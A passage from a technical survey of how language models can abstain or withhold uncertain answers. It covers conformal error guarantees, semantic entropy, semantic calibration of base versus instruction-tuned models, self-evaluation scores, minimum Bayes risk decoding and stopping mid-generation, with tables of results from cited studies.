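Lee and colleagues ran the method on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine. The generators were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, both very weak by 2026 standards. People labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, and a fifth of these served as test data. Another 10,000 answers from each model had no human labels. The target error rate was 25%, with a 2% chance of failure.

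The experiments used two confidence scores, sequence probability and self-consistency. Self-consistency measures how well an answer agrees with other answers the model gives to the same question. The full method can use either score or require both to be high. In the table, "missed" means that no threshold brought the bound down to 25% during calibration. The error rates in every row come from human entailment labels on the test data.

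| Generator | Definition of right | Confidence score | Coverage | Measured error | 25% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exact match | Sequence probability | 55.0% | 13.4% | Missed |
| GPT-3.5 | Exact match | Self-consistency | 53.3% | 9.1% | Missed |
| GPT-3.5 | Entailment | Sequence probability | 28.3% | 6.1% | Missed |
| GPT-3.5 | Entailment | Self-consistency | 77.7% | 17.9% | Met |
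| GPT-3.5 | Entailment | Chosen by the method | 73.3% | 15.9% | Met |
| Alpaca-7B | Exact match | Sequence probability | 15.8% | 3.6% | Missed |
| Alpaca-7B | Exact match | Self-consistency | 25.6% | 5.5% | Missed |
| Alpaca-7B | Entailment | Sequence probability | 15.8% | 3.6% | Missed |
| Alpaca-7B | Entailment | Self-consistency | 32.0% | 7.0% | Met |
| Alpaca-7B | Entailment | Chosen by the method | 31.7% | 6.9% | Met |

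All four exact-match runs missed the guarantee, as did the two entailment runs that used sequence probability alone. None of the six returned too many wrong answers, since every measured error rate was below 25%. With exact match, the algorithm counted so many good answers as wrong that it could not certify any threshold, so it used the threshold with the lowest bound. The coverage in those rows therefore doesn't show how many answers could have been returned safely.

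A cleaner comparison changes only the definition of a right answer. With GPT-3.5 and sequence probability, over 100 random splits of the data, the exact-match version never met the target in calibration, while the version with human entailment labels for every calibration answer always did. Sequence probability was therefore good enough to support a 25% guarantee when the labels were sound. The entailment runs that missed the target probably did so because of the extra allowance for pseudo-label errors.

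The best score depends on the data. On Natural Questions, a threshold on self-consistency gave higher coverage than one on GPT-3.5's sequence probability. On a second set of questions, with a target of 15%, sequence probability gave 86.1% coverage and self-consistency only 21.6%. The full method reached 85.0% on the second set, so it avoids a bad choice of score while giving up only 1.1 percentage points of coverage.

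The bounds are also loose. Alpaca's measured error was about 7%, far below the permitted 25%, so the system withheld many answers it could have returned. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that new questions resemble the calibration questions.

### Labels that belong to one generator

Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs human labels and that these labels apply only to the generator whose outputs people judged. A company that replaces its model has to label again. They reply that a moderately sized set of labels is enough, and 2,000 did suffice for a narrow editing task.

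Pseudo-labels reduce the need for human labeling but don't eliminate it. Lee and colleagues' method used three quarters of the human calibration labels and reached 73.3% coverage with GPT-3.5 and 31.7% with Alpaca. The fully supervised version used all of the labels, and its coverage, averaged over the two scores, was 75.4% with GPT-3.5 and 29.6% with Alpaca. The pseudo-label method still needed about 2,800 human labels for GPT-3.5 and 4,400 for Alpaca.

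Some of what a rejector learns may carry over to other generators. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether answers from several models are right. This model did better than predictors trained on a single target model, and it also worked on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, whose answers were not in its training data. It transferred less well between datasets. A company might therefore be able to keep its rejector when it changes models, but would have more reason to label new answers when its users start asking about new topics.

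### What entailment lets through

Entailment only requires that the reference follow from the answer. Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and the reference is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969." The model answers, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and all three astronauts spent a week on the surface." Only two of the three landed, and they stayed for less than a day. The answer still entails the reference, because "A and B" entails A even when B is false, so it counts as correct. If all 20 of a system's answers entail their references but 5 also contain a false claim like this, the FDR-E is zero even though a quarter of the answers are partly false. Longer answers leave more room for such claims.

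Requiring entailment in both directions would catch the invented week, because the reference does not imply it. It would also reject an answer that correctly added that the landing site was the Sea of Tranquility. Neither version can separate true additions from false ones, because the reference doesn't cover either.

Read strictly, the definition is also too harsh on vague answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the question is when the film about Benjamin Button came out. The reference answer is 25 December 2008, and the model gives only the year. Lee and colleagues mark this as correct, as most people would, but "2008" does not entail "25 December 2008". The entailment model's score is similarly lenient because it penalises only contradictions, and a vague answer contradicts very little. The labels therefore follow a looser standard than the formula. The reliability of such automatic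 labels matters for every proposal that uses them.

Lee and colleagues also assume that each question has a desired answer. This is reasonable for a question about the date of a film. But if the request is to suggest a name for a cat, the dataset might store "Felix" as the desired answer, and no other good name entails "Felix". Mohri and colleagues' version avoids this problem as long as people judge the output directly, since a person can accept "Misty" without any reference. That person must be able to tell a good output from a bad one.

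### Tests in place of references

Software can do much of the judging when the generated text is a computer program. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, count a generated program as correct if it gives the expected output on at least a share 1 − α of automatically generated tests. They produce the tests by fuzzing, which runs a reference program on many random and mutated inputs and records the outputs. This requires no human labeling, and the same tests work for any generator, but each problem needs a reference program.

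A finite number of tests can only estimate how often a program is right, so the method uses a lower confidence bound on the pass rate and adds the chance of a mistaken label, 5%, to its bound on the error rate. Jeong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four sets of programming problems:

| Problems | Target error | Error with no abstention | Coverage with exact match | Coverage with tests | Error with tests |
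|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 0.8% | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 16.5% |

Exact match doesn't work for code, because two programmers almost never write the same program character for character. Only APPS really tests the method, since GPT-4o met the target on the other three datasets without abstaining. The method still withheld more than 80% of the programs on HumanEval, probably because the dataset has so few problems that the bound stays wide.

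Jeong and colleagues set α to 0.35, so a program that fails 30% of its tests can count as right. This made little difference on APPS, where 22.4% of the returned programs were wrong under this looser standard, compared with 22.7% under the usual standard of passing every test. As with text, the definition works in only one direction, so a correct program may do everything the reference does and more. Jeong and colleagues consider this sufficient for code generation, but a program that returns the right result and also deletes a file would count as right unless the tests check for that.

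### Users as judges

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) replaces reference answers with user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the system draws a random confidence threshold, uses it to decide whether to answer or say "I don't know", and uses the feedback to make good thresholds more likely in later rounds. Selective risk becomes the share of returned answers that users marked as bad. The method allows for users who give feedback as unhelpfully as possible, so it doesn't need new questions to resemble old ones. But a user who asks because they don't know the answer may approve a confident mistake, and the system would then learn to keep making it.

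The kind of feedback also limits what a system can learn in principle. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies learners that must give one valid answer per round when each question has a set of them, a setting taken from language generation. It compares three kinds of feedback by regret, the number of extra mistakes a learner makes relative to the best rule in a given family. When no rule in the family is perfect, regret can stay constant, grow more slowly than the number of rounds, or grow in proportion to it, depending on the feedback. In the last case, the learner's error rate stays above the best rule's however many questions it answers.

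## Proposal two: replace the probability of a wording with the probability of a meaning

Proposal two adds up the model's own probabilities for texts that share a meaning, so it doesn't need the human labels that proposal one uses. In the Paris example, the three right texts total 0.90, so the model answers under Chow's rule with c = 0.2. "Canberra" and "Sydney" have different meanings, so they stay at 0.45 each and the model still rejects.

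The total is the probability of a semantic class, a group of differently worded answers that mean the same thing:

p(C | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all texts y in the class C.

Semantic classes behave much like the ten digits. Each text belongs to one class, so the class probabilities add up to 1, and on a question with a single right answer two classes can't both be right. (Questions with many right answers are a separate problem.) The largest class probability can therefore replace max p(y | x). But nobody can list all the texts in a class to add up their probabilities, and the total is useful for Chow's rule only if it matches how often the class is right.

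### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed estimating the classes from a handful of samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method, which works as follows:

1. The language model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with random sampling.
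2. A second model tests pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. It sees the question too, because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything.
3. The program goes through the answers in order. An answer joins an existing group if it and the group's first member entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new group.
4. The program estimates the probability of each group. It can add up the sequence probabilities of the members and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, or it can simply count what share of the samples fell into the group.
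5. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities, −Σ p(C) ln p(C). It is zero when all the samples mean the same thing and grows as they scatter.

If all the wrong answers in the Paris example form one class, the entropy falls from 1.26 over wordings to 0.33 over meanings. With probabilities of 0.45 each on "Canberra" and "Sydney" and 0.10 on one other answer, the entropy is 0.95 whether it is computed over wordings or meanings.

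Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on TriviaQA with OPT-30B, a 2022 model that got about half the questions right. Its ten samples per question contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. They evaluated each uncertainty score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.83, and just counting the different meanings reached 0.79.

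Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on 30 combinations of models and datasets, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The counting version did about as well as the version using sequence probabilities, so the method also works on commercial models whose interfaces hide those probabilities.

Grouping can go wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, they found that the entailment model had judged 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases correctly, and 95.5% of those from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage. A failure reported by Farquhar and colleagues resembles the Benjamin Button case. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. The year doesn't entail the date, so the program split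 these answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Better grouping wouldn't help detect errors that a model repeats. If the model answers "Sydney" every time, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

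Entropy also differs from the quantity Chow's rule uses, which is the probability of the top class. Suppose that probability is 0.8 on two questions. On one, a single rival has the other 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. On the other, twenty rivals have 0.01 each, and the entropy is 1.10. The expected loss from answering is 0.2 in both cases. A system that has to decide at a known c should therefore use the top class's probability, which has to be calibrated. Kuhn and colleagues didn't try to measure calibration because it would require the total probability of every way of saying the right answer, which they considered intractable.

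### The classifier inside a language model

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, got round the difficulty with more samples. Their starting point is a function B that reads a question x and a text z and returns the number of a semantic class. For the question about France, it might send "Paris" and "It's Paris" to class 1 and "Rome" to class 2. Applying B to everything the model might write turns the model into an ordinary classifier, with the class probabilities

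π(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all texts z with B(x, z) = k.

The largest of these probabilities is the semantic confidence, and the classifier predicts the class that has it. The prediction is right if B maps the reference answer to the same class. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every q, the prediction is right on a fraction q of the questions with semantic confidence q.

This is enough to restore Chow's rule in its simplest form, where a threshold of 1 − c on the semantic confidence makes the best use of the score without any labelled data. It isn't enough for the version with unequal penalties, which requires sound probabilities for all the classes. Nakkiran and colleagues consider that too much to expect in general.

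The estimate also needs enough samples. With ten samples, a class with a true probability of 0.6 would pass a threshold of 0.8 about 17% of the time, by turning up in at least eight of them. With the 50 samples that Nakkiran and colleagues draw for each question, it would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

Pretraining optimizes a model to predict the next token of existing texts, with no explicit objective for meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic calibration can still emerge, because a miscalibrated model has an easy way to lower its training loss.

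Suppose that on questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the top class is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down every text in that class by the same factor and scale up all the others, so that the class total drops to 60%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reference text. In 60% of cases the reference is in the top class, and its probability is multiplied by 6/7. In the other 40%, it is multiplied by 4/3. The average change in the loss is

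−(0.6 · ln(6/7) + 0.4 · ln(4/3)) ≈ −0.023,

which is an improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this works in both directions. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type, in which the scaling depends only on the semantic confidence, would lower its loss.

The proof doesn't show that training finds these adjustments. To conclude that it does, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier theory partly supports this assumption.

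Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes, because it can change the probability of a "Paris" answer only by changing the probabilities of single tokens, beginning with the first. An answer that starts with "The" may or may not name Paris, so the model needs to estimate, at each point in the text, how likely the answer is to end up in the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, the adjustment takes only a small extra computation. They present the full argument as a conjecture and test its predictions.

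It predicts that base models, which have only been through pretraining, will be calibrated when they can tell from the question alone which meanings they are likely to produce. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of minimizing the loss on existing texts. It also doesn't predict calibration for chain-of-thought answers, where the model works through a problem in writing before answering, because a model that could predict its final answer in advance would have little need for the working.

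### Calibrated base models and miscalibrated deployed ones

The tests covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The prompts included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. Where string matching wasn't enough, another language model served as B.

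Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The errors for Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how this differed from the other settings. Calibration error here is a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Style of answer | Calibration error |
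|---|---|---|
| Base | Short phrase | 0.017 |
| Base | Sentence | 0.031 |
| Base | Chain of thought | 0.203 |
| Instruction-tuned | Sentence | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | 0.126 |

Base models of every size were about equally well calibrated, whether or not they knew many of the answers. A weak model can be well calibrated if it has low confidence on most questions, but it must then abstain on most of them to keep its error rate low.

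Instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, were often overconfident. The kind of training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate good answers, and one trained first by imitation and then on preferences between pairs of answers. The imitation-trained model stayed fairly well calibrated, and imitation uses the same loss as pretraining. The model also trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated.

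Base models that used a chain of thought were instead underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject many correct answers.

A further test supports the proposed explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed over the classes. The easier these distributions were to learn, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The evidence comes from 15 combinations of model size and answer style on one dataset, and most of the badly calibrated combinations used chain-of-thought answers.

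This pattern is a problem for selective generation because the models people use are instruction-tuned, and the strongest ones reason at length before they answer. Calibration without labels is therefore found mainly in models that few companies would deploy. The ranking of answers by uncertainty does seem to survive. All the models in Farquhar and colleagues' sentence-length tests were chat or instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A company could use that ranking with a threshold chosen on labelled examples, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do for classifiers. This would need fewer labels than training a rejector, but it would still rely on them.

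### Training wrong answers to disagree

Another approach is to train the deployed model so that its samples agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. The model answers each training question eight times. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus equal to the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer gets only a bonus, equal to the share that disagree with it. The weight of the bonus grows during training.

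Suppose five of the eight answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney". Each "Canberra" agrees with four of the other seven and earns a bonus of 3/7. Each "Sydney" agrees with two and earns 5/7. If the three wrong answers had named three different cities, each would have earned the full bonus of 1. The bonus alone can't teach the model that Canberra is correct, so the model has to learn that from the reward for correctness. Yu and colleagues show that when nearly all the answers are wrong, the bonus mainly rewards variety.

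They trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and three others with free-form answers. The confidence score was exp(−semantic entropy), which is 1 when all samples agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two meanings. This score differs from the probability of the top class (the Paris example would get 0.72, not 0.90), but it can be calibrated in the same sense. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

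| Model | Calibration error at the start | After rewarding correctness only | After adding the bonus | AUROC at the start | AUROC with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

Rewarding correctness alone hardly changed calibration. The bonus improved both calibration and ranking, and average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training the Mistral model to state its confidence as a number gave almost the same calibration error, 0.133, but its average accuracy fell from 43% to 29%.

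An average gap of 11 to 13 percentage points is still too wide for a system that treats 1 − c as the actual chance of a wrong answer, and the gap varies between datasets. On MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, the Mistral model's error fell only from 0.301 to 0.251. The training partly corrects repeated errors, which semantic entropy can't detect by itself, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer loses the bonus. But the training requires questions whose right answers are already known.

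### Asking the model whether its answer is right

Sampling ten or fifty answers takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to show the model one answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" or "True" as a score. This reduces the free-form problem to a choice between two mutually exclusive labels. This self-evaluation score estimates η(x), the probability that the text is acceptable, which was learned from human labels in proposal one.

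Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tried several forms of the self-evaluation question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They sampled four answers to each question. In one method, the model judged each answer separately. In another, it picked the best answer from a multiple-choice list of all four, to which the researchers could add "None of the above". In a hybrid method, the model picked an answer from the list and then judged it separately, and the researchers lowered its score according to the probability of "None of the above".

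With PaLM-2 Large, a 2023 model, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.40, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Judging answers separately gave 0.74, and the hybrid gave 0.75. The probability of the chosen option gave only 0.53, because the model had to pick something even if all four answers were wrong. Using the probability of "None of the above" as a warning sign raised this to 0.73. The older GPT-3 reached only 0.52 with its best method, so evidently not every model can judge answers well.

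Newer models give equally uneven results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the self-evaluation score with two scores based on the answer's token probabilities, one averaged per token and the other summed. The models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote no text of their own. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

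| Test | Score | AURC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average per token | 0.364 | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Sum | 0.154 | 33.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-evaluation | 0.143 | 46.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Average per token | 0.416 | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Sum | 0.266 | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-evaluation | 0.371 | 0.3% |

With self-evaluation, the model could answer almost half of the science questions at 10% error. But summing the probabilities gave most of the improvement in AURC without a second query to the model. On the misconceptions, self-evaluation was clearly worse than the sum. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as correct. Summing also determines which answer is given, so the comparison isn't purely between scores. Phalod found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model of similar size trained on the output of a reasoning model,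 did worse with self-evaluation than with the per-token average on both tests.

The same training that disrupts semantic calibration also affects self-evaluation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For all six, the probability of "True" had a higher calibration error after instruction tuning. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rose from 0.043 to 0.318.

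Part of the problem is that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers to the instruction-tuned models, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On a version of MMLU without listed options, the models assigned "True" a probability that was 7.5 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as their own. When asked to state the probability as a percentage instead, they put it 16.5 points higher for those answers. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only on the multiple-choice version.

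Presenting the model's answer as the user's lowered the calibration error without retraining, but it didn't turn the scores into proper probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one option is right. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

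## Proposal three: choose by expected utility and let answers be better or worse

The general version of Chow's rule by Franc and colleagues allows a different penalty for each kind of error, so answers don't have to be simply right or wrong. The third proposal replaces the labels with texts and the penalties with a measure of how good each answer is. On this view the whole theory transfers, because Chow's rule is a case of maximizing expected utility in which abstaining is one of the available actions.

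*Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, applies this general version to a language model's answers, in which Chow's threshold is the special case where the loss is either 0 or 1. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows a graded loss, such as a measure of the factual errors in a long answer, but then turns the rule into a threshold on the probability that the answer is correct. That step works only when the loss is either 0 or 1, because the probability that an answer is correct doesn't determine its expected loss if the answer can be partly right.

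### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The standard way to choose a text by expected utility is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which comes from machine translation. Write u(y′, y) for the utility of returning y′ when the ideal answer is y. The model's own probabilities serve as beliefs about the ideal answer:

expected utility of y′ = sum of p(y | x) · u(y′, y) over all texts y.

The system returns the text with the highest expected utility if that utility is at least as high as the utility of abstaining, and otherwise abstains. In practice, it samples texts from the model and scores each one by its average utility against the whole sample. A sample of 64 texts takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons.

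If u is 1 for pairs of identical texts and 0 for all other pairs, the sum reduces to p(y′ | x) and the rule is Chow's, with 1 − c as the utility of abstaining. If u is 1 for any two texts with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability of a semantic class, as in proposal two.

Allowing utilities between 0 and 1 can change the decision. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model might give any of three answers. The user would be fairly happy with the right decade, so an answer that gives only that gets a utility of 0.7.

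| Candidate | Probability | Utility if the ideal answer is "1931" | If it is "1932" | If it is "the early 1930s" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.555 |
| "1932" | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.505 |
| "the early 1930s" | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.745 |

With c = 0.3, abstaining is worth 0.7. Chow's rule abstains because the most probable text has a probability of only 0.45. The expected-utility rule returns "the early 1930s", the text the model is least likely to write. With c = 0.6, both rules answer, but Chow's rule picks "1931". Grouping by meaning wouldn't change the decisions of Chow's rule, because the three answers don't all entail one another. The result depends on how much the user values a vague answer. If the user valued the vague answer at 0.6, its expected utility would be 0.66, and the system would abstain at c = 0.3.

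Expected utility also improves the choice of text, which the rejector in proposal one leaves to the generator. An empty translation has almost nothing in common with the other translations a model might produce, so it scores badly even when it is the most probable text. But the program can only choose among the texts in its sample, so it can't return "the early 1930s" if that answer isn't among them.

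### Calibration without right and wrong

Semantic entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a model that is certain of an answer and of many facts that support it. If each sample includes different facts, few samples entail one another, so the semantic entropy is high. A utility that compares only the answers avoids this problem. Wang and Holmes therefore measure a model's uncertainty by the highest expected utility it can achieve.

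Wang and Holmes also extend calibration to graded answers. A model is calibrated if, on questions where its expected utility is 0.7, its answers average 0.7 when scored against the reference answers. They tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families on 1,000 questions from each of five question-answering datasets. They drew ten samples per question and used GPT-4o-mini to rate how consistent the answers were. Expected utility was generally better calibrated than estimates obtained by asking the model whether its answer was true or how confident it was, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions.

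Instruction tuning harmed calibration less than the results of Nakkiran and colleagues would suggest. Except on TruthfulQA, it worsened the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B by much less than the 0.1 to 0.2 that earlier work had found for token probabilities. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the most common meaning, while Wang and Holmes used a judge's ratings of one randomly drawn answer, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

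A low expected utility may mean that the model lacks information or that the input allows many good answers. To separate the two, Wang and Holmes estimate how much the expected utility would rise if the model were given more examples. They tested this on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, with a utility based on overlapping characters. The system could send difficult sentences from a predictor given four example translations to one that was given 128 and needed more compute. With two GPT-4o models, choosing which sentences to send by the estimated improvement consistently beat choosing at random, while choosing by total uncertainty sometimes did not. As with cascades, this measures the benefit of sending a sentence to another predictor rather than the benefit of giving no answer.

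### Doubt about the model itself

Minimum Bayes risk decoding normally relies on the probabilities of a single model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) average over several settings of the model's parameters. Their training method learns a mean and a variance for each parameter, and the variance indicates how far the parameter can move without much harm. They either draw four models from this distribution or train four models separately, which takes four times as much training. They then pool the models' outputs and choose the text with the highest average utility.

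Four-model versions scored higher than a single model trained with a standard method on translation, but not on news summaries. With Gemma-2B, a small 2024 model fine-tuned to translate English into German, the standard model scored 19.9 BLEU and a single model with the mean parameters scored 19.7. Four drawn models scored 20.9 and four separately trained ones 21.2, with the same number of comparisons. On news summaries, the standard model scored 33.6 for word overlap, slightly above the 33.4 of both four-model versions.

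Daheim and colleagues tested abstention with small German-to-English translation models. They ranked sentences by expected utility and measured translation quality on the top-ranked share. When the models drew translations at random, the ranking worked even with one model, and better with several. When beam search produced the translations, ranking with a single model failed completely, but combining several models' outputs worked much better. Beam search tends to return very similar texts, which probably match one another even when the translation is bad.

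Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, compared agreement among samples with simpler scores. One of their measures, the average similarity between all pairs of samples, equals average expected utility if similarity is the utility. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0 means the measure is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 means it matches a perfect ordering.

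| Measure | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.191 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.563 | 0.458 |
| Perplexity combined with disagreement | 0.571 | 0.617 | 0.450 |

Perplexity also beat average agreement on all three tasks with two other models. The best results usually came from multiplying a token-based uncertainty score by the returned text's average dissimilarity to the samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this combination as a minimum Bayes risk method, but Vashurin and colleagues call the multiplication a heuristic. The product is no longer a text's expected utility, so a system can use it to rank texts for rejection but can't compare it with the utility of abstaining.

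### Partly withheld answers and ambiguous requests

With graded utilities, a system can also express doubt about part of an answer. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) does this for code suggestions by marking each token as sure or unsure. It treats samples from the model as programs the user might want to write. In a simplified example, a sure token has a utility of 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user deletes it. An unsure token has a utility of 0.7 if kept and −0.3 if deleted, because the user will check it anyway.

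If the user keeps a token with probability q, the expected utility is 2q − 1 for marking it sure and q − 0.3 for marking it unsure. The best choice is therefore to mark the token sure if q is at least 0.7, mark it unsure if q is between 0.3 and 0.7, and leave it out if q is lower. This rule has two thresholds, while Chow's has one. On three programming tasks, the full method gave a better trade-off between correct and incorrect predictions than scores based on token probabilities. Proposal four makes similar decisions about claims in prose.

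Some requests have no ideal answer that experts would agree on. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) studies replies to students, where teachers prefer different strategies, and reviews of research papers, where reviewers give the same paper different scores. Its main rule averages a text's utility over the possible strategies or scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A more cautious rule considers only the worst case within a conformal prediction set, a list intended to contain the right strategy or score 95% of the time.

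In tutoring, averaging raised the mean reward from 0.858 for random samples to 0.892, while the worst-case rule lowered it to 0.809. The prediction sets contained 77% of the possible strategies on average, often including poor ones such as generic replies and giving away the solution, so the worst-case rule favored texts that suited them. For reviews, averaging improved every quality rating, though the worst-case rule did better on some criteria with one of the three models.

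These gains may not depend much on accurate predictions of the score. The model that predicted review scores was right only about a third of the time. Using human reviews instead raised its accuracy to 58.6% on one dataset without significantly changing the quality of the chosen texts. Daheim and Gurevych didn't test abstention. With sets this wide, a system that abstained whenever the worst case was bad would probably abstain on many requests it could handle well.

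### Stopping in mid-generation

A model that reasons at length may go wrong long before it reaches an answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system abstain at any token. Before each new token, it compares two numbers:

- the value of continuing, which is the expected reward of the finished answer given the prompt and the text so far. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the probability that the final answer will be correct.
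- the abstention reward, a fixed number for the worth of stopping, for example to pass the question to a person.

The system stops and abstains as soon as the value of continuing falls below the abstention reward. If the values are exact, the expected reward is at least as high as it would be if the system never abstained, or if it decided only once, from the prompt, whether to abstain.

But this rule can stop too early. Suppose the abstention reward is 0.5, the current value is 0.4, and the next step will show whether the answer will be right. Stopping now gives a reward of 0.5. Waiting one step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the option of abstaining, for an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues account for this possibility of recovery when they compare their rule with a decision at a fixed later token. They prove that the rule is optimal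 among all abstention rules if the underlying model already writes the best possible answers. Stopping early also saves tokens, a benefit the reward doesn't include.

To estimate the value, they train a small network on the language model's internal activations. They give every position in a finished solution the same training label, either "right" or "wrong". They tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini on school mathematics and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows each model's accuracy on the competition problems it finished when it abstained on 90% of the set.

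| Model | No abstention | Best decision from the prompt | Best decision at token 100 | Decision at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Stopping at any token was the most accurate method at every abstention rate on both datasets. It saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt at 10% abstention, and 92–95% as many at 90%. All the baselines decide early, so the comparison doesn't show whether judging finished solutions would be more accurate. In a separate test on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, stopping at any token left Qwen with no toxic completed responses at 30% abstention, while the best alternative achieved this only at 60%.

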